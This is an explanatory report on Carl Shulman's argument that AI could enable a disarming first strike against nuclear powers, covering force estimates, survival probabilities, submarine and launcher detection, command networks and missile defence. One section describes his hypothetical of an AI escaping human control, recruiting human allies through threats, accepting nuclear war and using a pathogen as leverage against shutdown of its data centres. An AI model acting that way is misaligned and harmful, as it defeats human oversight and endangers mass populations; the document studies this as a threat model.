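# Carl Shulman on AI, disarming first strikes and the nuclear second strike

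## What is a nuclear second strike, and where does Carl Shulman discuss it?

A nuclear second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been attacked. The idea is central to nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat is credible only if the state would still have working weapons, and a way to order their use, after the attack. A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. Nuclear-armed states have spent heavily for decades to make sure no rival could carry one out.

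Carl Shulman, an independent researcher on advanced AI, has argued in podcast interviews that AI could undo much of that work, mainly by finding the submarines and vehicles that now survive by hiding.

### Why retaliation makes a state hard to coerce

Suppose a stronger state demands territory from a weaker one and threatens nuclear attack if it refuses. If the stronger state can destroy every weapon the weaker one has, the threat is believable, because the stronger state could carry it out with little harm to itself. If even a handful of the weaker state's missiles would survive and reach their targets, the stronger state could lose several cities by carrying out the threat. The weaker state can then refuse, and both governments know it. The number of weapons that would survive an attack matters much more than the size of the two arsenals beforehand.

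China relied on this reasoning for decades. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) note in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that as recently as 2020 the Pentagon put the Chinese stockpile in the low 200s, a small fraction of the American one. China's stated policy is still to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires, but Beijing has never defined that level, and the arsenal has roughly tripled since 2020.

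A complete disarming first strike against many launchers is unlikely to succeed unless the attacker has a very high chance of destroying each one. If an attacker destroys each of *n* launchers independently with probability *p*, the chance of destroying all of them is *p* to the power *n*, and the expected number of survivors is *n*(1 − *p*). China has about 132 mobile launchers (vehicles that carry a nuclear missile and survive by moving and hiding) for intercontinental-range missiles. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one would have roughly one chance in 870 of destroying them all, and should expect six or seven to survive. At 99 per cent, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 27 per cent.

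The result of that calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A method of finding launchers that works against one may well work against all of them, in which case the attacker's odds of destroying every launcher are much better than the formula gives. The method could just as well fail against all of them for a single reason, such as a decoy the attacker did not know about. An attacking government would have to judge which case it was in before launching, and its doubt helps deter it from attacking.

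Missile defence also matters, because interceptors, which destroy missiles or warheads in flight, might be unable to stop a full Russian attack but still able to stop the few missiles left after a disarming first strike. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russian leaders have long seen American missile defence as a real future risk to their ability to retaliate, and that this is one of the motives for Russia's modernisation programme.

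### How states make their forces survive

Ballistic missile submarines carry long-range nuclear missiles and survive by staying hidden. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, their chapter for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), say the case for them rests on their relative invulnerability to surprise attack. They have this protection only at sea. Eight to ten of the 14 American boats are on patrol at any time, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*, and an attacker would know where to find the rest. Longer-range missiles let a submarine threaten distant targets while staying closer to home. From waters near China, the country's older JL-2 missile could reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the continental United States. Its replacement, the JL-3, flies more than 10,000 kilometres and can reach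 more of the United States. Submarines can also be destabilising, because a boat close to another country's coast can hit targets there much faster than a land-based missile could.

Mobile launchers on land also depend on concealment. China keeps launchers in tunnels dispersed across large mountainous areas, and Kristensen and colleagues conclude that even a large nuclear adversary could not prevent China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles. They state this categorically but give no calculation to support it. Their conclusion is reasonable given what states can do today, but better surveillance could overturn it.

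A missile silo is a reinforced underground launch tube, and its location is not secret. Researchers have mapped China's three new silo fields, with 120, 110 and 90 silos, from commercial satellite images. The missiles are protected by the concrete around them and by the number of silos, which stand about three kilometres apart so that an attacker has to aim at each one. Missiles that carry several warheads weaken this protection, because a single one could destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos. Kristensen and Korda point out that this vulnerability puts leaders under pressure in a crisis to fire their missiles before losing them.

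One answer to a disarming first strike is launch on warning, a policy of firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. Russia and the United States have kept missiles on high alert for decades to make this possible. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, and nearly all of them belong to those two countries. China seems to be building the means to do the same. The US Department of Defense assesses that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. In a Chinese exercise in November 2021, umpires told a missile battalion that an incoming strike would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander ordered a launch on the spot instead of an evacuation. Kristensen and colleagues caution that none of this proves a formal change of policy. Launch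 on warning makes silos much harder to disarm, but it leaves a government only minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

Bombers survive by taking off before an attack arrives, so they need warning. Russian bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons, and crews would need hours or days to arm them. Attacks far weaker than a nuclear strike can destroy them on the ground. Ukrainian drones are believed to have destroyed seven of Russia's Tu-95 bombers in June 2025.

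Surviving weapons are useless if nobody can order their launch, so the command network has to survive the attack too. In Russia, three people are believed to hold the briefcases that can authorise nuclear use, and an order from the president needs the signature of one of the other two. Russia also keeps three Sirena-M units at Yurya, which carry no warheads and transmit launch codes as a back-up. Attacking such a network could itself lead to nuclear use, because Russia's 2024 deterrence policy includes enemy action against critical infrastructure that would disrupt its nuclear forces' response among the conditions for using nuclear weapons.

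Only China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can order a launch. Most Chinese warheads are stored apart from their missiles, and units would have to bring the two together in a crisis. Kristensen and colleagues think there would be time to do this, since an attack is more likely to follow a period of rising tension than to come without warning. If they are wrong, China has more to lose from a surprise attack than Russia or the United States.

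### American, Russian and Chinese forces in 2026

The most widely used public estimates come from SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda lead the work for both, so agreement between the two sets of figures is not independent confirmation. The estimates have also become harder to make. After September 2022, Russia stopped supplying data under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

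| Estimates for early 2026 | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Of these, deployed on missiles or at bases | 1,770 | 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Silo launchers for intercontinental missiles | 400 | 126 | 343 |
| Mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | none | 198 | 132 |
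| Bombers with a nuclear role | 65 | 60 | 20 |

The stockpile figures exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, about 1,342 in the United States and about 1,020 in Russia. The Chinese silo figure counts launchers, and it is uncertain how many of them hold missiles. The Pentagon says China has loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos in its new fields, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. China also has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a mobile missile with regional range, and perhaps a third of those launchers have a nuclear role.

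The United States relies heavily on its submarines, which carry about 970 of its roughly 1,670 deployed long-range warheads, compared with 400 on missiles in silos and about 300 at bomber bases. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the United States cut the number of missiles on each submarine from 24 to 20 under New START.

Russia relies more on land-based missiles. It has about 892 warheads deployed on them, 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the land-based share as a majority, but it is just under half in Kristensen and colleagues' figures, though still the largest. About three in five of Russia's land-based intercontinental missiles are on mobile launchers.

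China depends even more on land-based missiles. Of the 601 Chinese warheads that can be matched to particular missiles and aircraft, 509 are for land-based missiles, 72 for submarines and 20 for bombers. The Pentagon expects China's stockpile to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

Because of these differences, no single advance in surveillance would threaten all three states equally. Reliable tracking of submarines would hurt the United States most. If vehicles could be tracked reliably, Russia and China would be hurt more than the United States, though Russia would still have its submarines and both would still have silos from which they could launch on warning.

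### Shulman and the interviews

Shulman's remarks on nuclear forces are part of a larger argument about the pace of AI, which repeatedly uses two terms. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that happens when AI does the research that improves AI. A decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014), is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others.

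Nuclear weapons are an obvious reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would let one country dominate the others. Even if a country came out of one with a far larger economy and far better conventional weapons than its rivals, a rival with a secure second strike could still refuse its demands. That reason would be much weaker if AI could also take away the second strike.

Shulman works on the economics, strategy and ethics of advanced AI, and has written with Bostrom on the moral standing of digital minds. He is better known among AI researchers than to the public. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him at length, and says his work has greatly influenced how leaders in the field picture the world their technology would create.

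Three recordings are relevant here. The earliest is the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, from June 2023. It runs for three hours and seven minutes and is the second half of a conversation of about seven hours with Dwarkesh Patel. The other two are from 80,000 Hours in 2024. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* lasts a little over four hours and deals mostly with economic growth once AI can do almost all work (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The second part covers government and politics.

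Shulman spends only a few minutes on nuclear forces. In the 2023 episode, he mentions hidden submarines and truck-borne missiles in an answer that starts at about the 47th minute and lasts less than three minutes, much of it about conventional war. About five minutes later, he spends a little over three minutes on whether the threat of mutual destruction would deter a hostile AI. Both passages come from a discussion of how AI systems might seize power from humans, with or without human allies, not from an analysis of the military balance between the United States and China. At the start of the second part of the 2024 interview, while discussing when a pause in AI development would be most useful, he names the undermining of nuclear deterrence as one of the threats that arrive once AI can automate its own improvement.

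Shulman does not appear to have written about the nuclear argument at greater length, though he has published on arms control and on races to build AI. In the 2023 passage on submarines and trucks, he gives no sensor ranges, dates or probability of success.

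## How does Shulman think AI could disarm a nuclear power?

Shulman has described two ways in which AI could disarm a nuclear power. In his 2023 scenario, the attackers are human allies of an AI that has escaped human control, and their advantage is software good enough to find hidden weapons. In his 2024 scenario, a state attacks after its robot-run industry has grown by several orders of magnitude, and its advantage is mostly the amount of equipment it can build. The 2023 scenario could happen much sooner because it does not depend on transforming the economy first.

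### The 2023 argument: finding hidden weapons

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman compared an AI takeover to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which local people with grievances against the Aztecs made up most of the invading force. He said a hostile AI could similarly recruit human factions with threats and offers of technology, and that it would need fewer allies if it could make each one stronger.

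Shulman began with forces the allies already have. After an intelligence explosion, algorithms would be much better at using sensor data to locate opposing forces, and at aiming weapons at them. AI might find all of a rival's ballistic missile submarines this way, and the allies could then strike first. It might also find mobile launchers. He gave the example of India and Pakistan, where he said the threat of a disabling strike leads governments to move their nuclear weapons around.

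Shulman thinks this could happen fairly quickly, because better software makes existing equipment more effective and new equipment can follow later. Earlier in the episode, he said that an AI with little physical equipment of its own would favour methods that depend mainly on knowledge.

He added that cyber attacks could disable the capabilities of countries outside the alliance. He did not say whether he meant nuclear command networks, conventional forces or something else, so the remark is weak evidence that he thinks hacking could stop a nuclear launch. He also did not mention silos, from which a rival could still launch missiles on warning of an attack.

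### Why retaliation might not deter a rogue AI

Later in the episode, Shulman also suggested that nuclear deterrence might fail even if every weapon survived, because an AI might not fear retaliation the way a government does. Developers constantly create and delete copies of AI systems during training, and Shulman reasoned that goals that persist through that process are unlikely to depend much on any one copy surviving.

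Such an AI could accept a nuclear war, or start one, as long as some copies of it survived with enough equipment to rebuild industry. Shulman imagined remote facilities with machines that could make more machines and slowly regrow an industrial economy after most human workers had died.

He called this equipment the main limit on the argument. With present technology it would have to be very large, because making something like a computer chip depends on enormous supply chains. The AI would first have to develop much more compact manufacturing. Shulman also thought that rival AI factions unable to coordinate would have reason to avoid destroying each other, since any two that fought would end up worse off than those that stayed out.

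An AI might also acquire its own deterrent. Shulman argued that if it could design a pathogen able to kill most people, it would be on a par with the nuclear superpowers. Governments might then hesitate to destroy its data centres, because the AI could retaliate and would have little reason to fear retaliation from them.

This reasoning does not apply to a state that controls its AI, because its leaders and citizens would still die in a nuclear war. Such a state has to destroy or block the rival's weapons.

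### The 2024 argument: overwhelming a rival with equipment

Shulman said in 2023 that a major power left out of an AI-driven industrial expansion would be helpless against one that had gone through it. He explained how in the 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. Once AI can control robots well enough to replace human workers, a shortage of workers no longer limits industrial growth, and factories can make the machines for more factories. Military production can grow along with the rest of industry.

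Weapons without human operators can also be far smaller. Shulman talked of 100 billion drones the size of insects or mice. They would have to act on their own, because there would be too few people to steer them and an opponent could block their radio signals.

The attacker could undermine nuclear deterrence by building thousands or tens of thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. It could also send similar numbers of tiny drones behind the rival's lines to find and sabotage its nuclear weapons. The interceptors fill a gap in the 2023 argument because they could, in principle, stop missiles that the rival launched on warning.

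Shulman said that a war with a country one or two years behind in technology "might be no contest". He meant that the leading state could disable the rival's military while suffering and inflicting few casualties, not merely come out of a nuclear war less badly damaged. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that this would make an attack more tempting because people would have fewer moral qualms about it, and Shulman agreed.

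| | 2023 argument | 2024 argument |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Human allies of a rogue AI | A state one or two years ahead of its rival |
| Means of finding weapons | AI interprets sensor data | Large numbers of tiny drones search the rival's territory |
| Means of stopping them | The allies strike submarines and mobile launchers first, with cyber attacks in support | Drones sabotage weapons, and interceptors destroy missiles in flight |
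| Role of industrial growth | Comes later and strengthens the allies further | Comes first and supplies the equipment |
| What must already be true | AI has escaped human control and found allies, and sensors pick up enough for better software to locate the weapons | Robots can expand industry with little human labour, and the rival has not caught up |

Wiblin introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the interview and used it twice. Shulman accepted the term but did not use it himself. When Wiblin first raised the danger that one bloc might gain such an advantage, Shulman called it one of the biggest difficulties in negotiating over advanced AI. He also said that AI had not so far affected the great powers' ability to deter one another.

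### How fast industry would have to grow

In Shulman's example, an industry doubles 12 times in a year, so it ends up with 2 to the power 12, or 4,096, times as much equipment. Suppose two countries begin with equal industries, and each industry doubles every *d* months once it starts growing. If one country has a head start of *L* months, it will have 2 to the power *L*/*d* times as much equipment as the other for as long as both keep growing.

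| Doubling time | Advantage from a one-year lead | Advantage from a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,096 times | about 16.8 million times |
| 2 months | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 3 months | 16 times | 256 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 4 times |

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. China has 475 land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles, counting both silos and mobile launchers. A state that began with 116 interceptors and doubled them every month for a year would have 4,096 times as many, or about 1,000 for each launcher. If its industry doubled every six months, it would have roughly one for each after a year. Shulman's tens of thousands of interceptors per missile therefore depend on doubling times of a month or two, or on a longer lead.

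He bases such short times on how quickly equipment could pay for itself. An advanced AI chip cost about $30,000 at the time of the interview, which a skilled worker on $100 an hour earns in 300 hours. If a chip could do that worker's job around the clock, it would earn the price of another chip in less than two weeks. Industrial robots cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and Shulman thought that with good enough software a robot could replace several factory workers and pay for itself in well under a year.

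Shulman noted that the best solar panels, in a sunny desert, can return the energy used to make them in about eight months. A tenfold improvement would cut that to a little under a month, but fast expansion would lengthen the payback time because new factories take energy to build. He concluded that energy production could probably reach a doubling time of about one month.

Earning enough to buy a chip doesn't create the factory needed to make it, and Shulman accepted that very fast expansion would push prices up. A more serious problem is that an industrial system can grow only as fast as its slowest essential part. Shulman gave the one-month figure for energy, but for robots he said only "well under a year", so twelve doublings a year is optimistic even by his own estimates. Wiblin pointed out that larger and more complicated organisms usually take longer to double their numbers, and asked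 whether a complicated economy would be slow for the same reason. Shulman agreed that this trend exists in nature but still expected very rapid growth.

Shulman said it was more likely than not that a transformation of this general kind would at least clearly begin within 20 years. That estimate covers the economic change as a whole, and he gave no separate odds that a state would use it to disarm a nuclear rival.

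### Outgrowing a rival without attacking it

Shulman thought that a leading state might not need to attack, and that outgrowing its rival would raise even fewer moral objections than a bloodless attack.

Growth on Earth would eventually reach physical limits. By Shulman's figures, people use about 10 trillion watts, and about 200,000 trillion watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5 to 10 per cent of that sunlight would supply 1,000 to 2,000 times present energy use, which amounts to ten or eleven doublings. After that, a country's industrial power would depend mainly on how much territory and sunlight it controlled.

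Most of those resources have no owner. Much of the sunlight that reaches Earth's surface falls on oceans outside any country's territory, and no state owns the Moon or the asteroids. A country with a year's head start could send machines there that build more machines, and they might occupy most of the valuable resources before anyone else could follow. Rivals that later acquired the same technology could still be unable to catch up, because the resources they needed would already be taken. Shulman thought they could not seize them by force either, since the leader would have far more equipment.

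A second strike offers poor protection against this. A government probably wouldn't start a nuclear war, and lose its own cities, because another country had put machines on the Moon. The leading country could avoid attacking its rival's nuclear forces while it grew, and might eventually have enough equipment to disarm them.

### Does the Gulf War support the argument?

Shulman's main historical evidence is the defeat of Iraq by American-led forces. In 2023 he recalled a casualty ratio of around 100 to 1 in the opening battles of both Iraq wars, and in 2024 he put the ratio in the 1991 Gulf War at "hundreds or 1,000 to 1". He attributed much of this imbalance to the accuracy of guided weapons.

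Iraq's defeat was one-sided. Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), a study of why the coalition's losses were so low, counts 240 dead among 795,000 coalition troops. The American corps that did the heaviest fighting destroyed as many as 2,574 Iraqi tanks and armoured troop carriers and lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire, a ratio of about 70 to 1. Shulman's figure of 1,000 to 1 is doubtful as a count of deaths, because it would mean that about 240,000 Iraqis died, from an army that numbered in the hundreds of thousands.

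Biddle disputes that technology was the main reason for the low losses. US Marines with tanks designed in the 1960s also suffered few losses, and in American training exercises, units with the most modern tanks usually lost to a skilled opposing force that simulated older Soviet tanks. Biddle argues that advanced weapons allowed skilled troops to punish Iraqi mistakes with unusual severity. For example, Iraq's Republican Guard had piled sand around its vehicles instead of digging them into the ground, which revealed their positions without protecting them. Its forward posts also gave no warning of the attack.

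Biddle tested this explanation with a detailed computer simulation of the Battle of 73 Easting, changing one or more conditions in each run.

| Conditions in the simulation | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As in the real battle | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and receive warning | almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis receive warning but do not dig in properly | about 2 |
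| Iraqis make both mistakes, but Americans lack heat-detecting sights and control of the air | 40 |
| Iraqis make both mistakes, but Americans advance in a scattered formation | more than 25 |

These results make the Gulf War a weaker guide to what better technology could do against a competent nuclear power. But correcting only one of the two mistakes barely helped the Iraqis, and Biddle concludes that the more advanced the attacker is, the fewer mistakes a defender can safely make. Crews of submarines and mobile launchers would have to hide almost perfectly, month after month. AI could also supply some of the skill that Biddle considers essential, since Shulman expects it to pilot vehicles and coordinate forces as well as aim weapons.

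The bigger problem with the comparison is that a disarming first strike has to destroy nearly everything. Before the ground war, coalition aircraft attacked Iraqi forces for about six weeks with almost no opposition. They destroyed about 48 per cent of the tanks, and less than 24 per cent of the Republican Guard's. About 2,000 tanks survived. That was an excellent result for the coalition, but it would be a disaster for a nuclear attacker if a similar share of the enemy's missiles survived.

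Patel raised a related objection in 2023, that poorly armed fighters had defeated the United States in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Shulman replied that American forces in both wars could destroy any fixed position, and that legal and moral limits had kept them from suppressing insurgents. He added that AI would make insurgents easier to find because it could monitor the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones. This surveillance might help find a mobile launcher on a public road, but it would not help find a submarine.

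### How far the premises hold in late 2026

Both arguments assume that AI will take over much of the work of improving AI, and there is now good evidence that this has begun. The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

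The size of the effect is uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But outsiders cannot check that conclusion because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

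Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold of dramatic acceleration, which the company would cross if AI were plausibly making overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seems to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

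Shulman said in 2024 that the time AI software takes to double in capability might fall from about a year to six months, then three, then one. Doubling the pace of progress would be roughly the first of those steps. The later steps may depend on skills that AI still lacks. In METR's original tests, the length of task that leading models could complete, measured by how long people took, doubled every four months. METR updated those tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its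 staff considered none of the results useful.

The industrial growth in the 2024 argument is much further away. Shulman said then that a lack of capable control software was holding robotics back, and faster AI research should help with that. But METR's findings are about software, and are little help in predicting how soon robots could build factories, mines and power plants without people. Wiblin said the world economy doubles about every 15 years, so an industry that doubled every month would grow about 180 times as fast.

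## Could AI find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they are used?

AI could remove some of the obstacles to a disarming first strike, but the attacker would still need near-perfect results. If it had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, independently of the others, it would have only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all, and on average two would survive. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 200, it would need about a 99.97 per cent chance of destroying each one.

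The attacker must also find each launcher, track it until a weapon arrives, and then destroy it. If each of these three steps works 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of destroying all 200 launchers is only about 55 per cent.

A shared weakness can greatly change these odds. Suppose all 200 launchers depend on one command network, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of disabling it. There is a 99 per cent chance that no launcher can fire and a 1 per cent chance that all of them can. The average number able to fire is two, as before, but the attacker is far more likely to escape retaliation.

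Experts disagree about how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. When they discussed the subject with 80,000 Hours in March 2026, Winter-Levy said most academics see little value in destroying 90 per cent of Russian or Chinese weapons if the other 10 per cent would still get through. American policy has long put more weight on limiting the damage, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, AI could matter well before it made a complete disarming first strike possible.

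### Silos and the case for growing vulnerability

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. They summarised their 2017 article *The New Era of Counterforce* in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017 the chance was about 90 per cent, because submarines could determine their own positions more accurately and missiles had better guidance. Lieber and Press concluded that an attack could plausibly eliminate an arsenal of 200 silos.

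Two such warheads aimed at each silo would have a 99 per cent chance of destroying it if their failures were independent, which would leave an average of two silos out of 200. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, puts the chance at 96 per cent for two warheads from American land-based missiles, which would leave an average of eight. Attackers could once aim no more than two missile warheads at a silo, because one explosion might destroy the warheads that followed. Press argues that better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem, so an attacker could now use three or more.

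More accurate missiles can also carry less powerful warheads. The distance at which a warhead can destroy a silo grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so halving the average miss distance allows a warhead one-eighth as powerful. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that this could reduce deaths in a disarming first strike from millions to tens of thousands, and so make leaders more willing to order one.

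None of this depends much on AI, since the silos' locations are already known. A rival could also still launch on warning. AI matters more for finding weapons that survive by hiding. Lieber and Press think hiding is also getting harder, because there are more kinds of sensors, they can collect data for longer, and computers can analyze much more of the data.

### Submarines

Seawater is almost opaque to radar, so navies mostly search for submarines by listening. Only low-frequency sound travels far under water, the ocean distorts it, and modern submarines are very quiet compared with the background noise. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

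AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Much of its value would come from rejecting false contacts. Suppose a navy divides 26 million square kilometres of ocean into a million cells, and its sensors falsely detect a submarine in one cell out of 10,000. Each sweep would produce about 100 false contacts, while the United States has eight to ten ballistic missile submarines on patrol. Better software could rule out some false contacts, but it could not find a submarine if no sensor picked up its signal.

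Pimpale suggests new sensors as well as better software. In some conditions, satellite radar can detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites that send out pulses of light might find even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Both methods would give only occasional sightings, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine once it was found. The case for a disarming first strike depends heavily on how often the satellites would miss a submarine, which Pimpale does not estimate.

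Navies can respond by making submarines quieter, jamming sensors, or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home, where they can guard the surrounding water with their own sensors. Winter-Levy cited a recent paper in which Tom Stefanick concludes that ballistic missile submarines will probably remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years.

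The Cold War gives some support to both sides. Lieber and Press say that at times the United States trailed every Soviet ballistic missile submarine at sea. Winter-Levy accepts that the US Navy tracked them better than most people realise, but says it was never able to carry out a disarming first strike. Both accounts can be true, because an attacker would also have had to destroy the rest of the Soviet arsenal at the same time.

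Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. American submarines have direct access to two oceans, so the Soviet experience is weaker evidence about them. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking that American submarines were becoming vulnerable.

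Press's more worrying point is that the Soviet Union often did not know how well the United States was tracking its submarines. A breakthrough in detection could make a country's safest weapons vulnerable without the country knowing.

### Mobile launchers

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. American satellites and aircraft probably collect more data than analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers in public, which provides images for training software. Satellite radar can see through cloud and darkness. Lieber and Press note that American-led forces had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, when sensors were much less capable.

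Information about a moving target goes out of date quickly. After ten minutes, a launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 20 minutes, the area is four times as large. Roads, terrain and software that predicted the launcher's route would narrow the search. Winter-Levy pointed out that most public studies assume the attacker would bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads, so a smaller area would require fewer warheads per launcher.

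The defender can enlarge the area again by driving its launchers faster. It can also hide them in tunnels, cover roads with netting, or build decoys. If China built nine decoys for each of its 132 intercontinental launchers, an attacker that couldn't tell them apart would have to destroy all 1,320 vehicles. The decoys would have to move and behave like real launchers, or AI might learn to ignore them.

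Some countermeasures are already in use. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) reports that Russia has developed a laser called Peresvet to dazzle satellites that might spot its mobile missiles. Russia's defence minister said in 2019 that at least five mobile missile divisions had it. In a crisis, a state could go further and destroy the satellites. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) says that mobile missiles and the methods of finding them evolve in response to each other, so neither side is likely to win a lasting victory unless the other falls far behind.

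### Command networks

An attack on the command network could prevent the launch of weapons that the attacker never found. AI might help locate mobile command posts or find flaws in the software that carries orders. Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to weaken these networks, and the hardest to assess.

Some parts of the network would survive even if an attacker knew everything about them. A bunker 700 metres underground can withstand a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and nuclear states each use a variety of radio frequencies and software so that one flaw does not disable everything. Press adds that American nuclear weapons generally do not rely on outside signals for guidance, partly because an enemy could use the receiver to interfere with the weapon.

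An attacker also could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and a defender who found it might think a nuclear attack was starting. The attacker would have to practise on a model of the network built from incomplete knowledge. Pimpale, who is much less confident than Winter-Levy that deterrence will last, also thinks an outright hack of an early-warning system is unlikely, and expects AI to cause delay and confusion instead. Delay could still help an attacker that needed a few more minutes to destroy mobile launchers.

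Even if an attack silences a government, retaliation may still follow. British submarine commanders carry a letter in which the prime minister may instruct them to retaliate if they conclude that Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if it detected signs that the leadership was dead.

### Missile defence

An interceptor can try to hit a long-range missile while its engines are burning, while its warheads coast through space, or as they fall back through the atmosphere.

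Interception in space is difficult mainly because light decoys follow the same path as heavy warheads. AI could compare data from many sensors to tell them apart, but it would need examples to learn from, and a rival can hide its decoys or run misleading tests. Press is more optimistic, and argues that better radars are making it possible for defences to "mop up" the few missiles left after a first strike.

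The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) concludes that no existing system has proved effective against realistic long-range missile threats. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency rejected the same conclusion in the 2022 edition, citing successful tests, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022).

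Interceptors in orbit could attack a missile before it releases decoys, but they have only a few minutes to reach it. They also circle the Earth, so at any moment most are too far away. The Society estimated how many would have to be in orbit to keep at least one within reach of each North Korean missile.

| North Korean missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
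|---|---|---|
| 1 with liquid fuel | 400 | 500 |
| 10 with liquid fuel | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 with solid fuel | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 with solid fuel | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Solid-fuel missiles are harder to stop because they burn for only about 170 seconds, compared with 289 for the liquid-fuel model. Based on the table, AI software that immediately decided to fire would cut the number of interceptors needed against solid-fuel missiles by more than half. But nobody would have time to check whether the launch was an attack or a peaceful rocket.

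Stein and colleagues use a simpler method for China's silos. If the size of the launch area is ignored, the number of interceptors needed is roughly

*N* = 4*nR*² sin *L* / (*vT*)²

where *n* is the number of missiles launched together, *R* is the Earth's radius, *L* is the highest latitude to be covered, and *v* is the interceptor's speed. *T* is the time for which the missile burns, minus the time needed to detect it and fire.

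For interceptors travelling at 4 kilometres a second, with a 190-second burn and 30 seconds to react, this gives about 270 interceptors per missile, or roughly 29,000 for the 110 silos in China's Hami field. If the missiles burned for only 100 seconds, the number would rise to about 1,400 per missile. The Society's figures are higher partly because it assumes a shorter burn than 190 seconds and allows time for interceptors to accelerate.

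Shulman's "thousands, tens of thousands" of interceptors for each missile is therefore less overwhelming than it sounds. If the interceptors were in orbit, 3,600 of them might provide a single shot at one solid-fuel missile. The earlier example of monthly doubling produced about 1,000 interceptors for each Chinese launcher, which would be ample by Stein and colleagues' method but too few by the Society's. Shulman did not say where the interceptors would be based, but his highest figures would allow several shots at each missile by either method.

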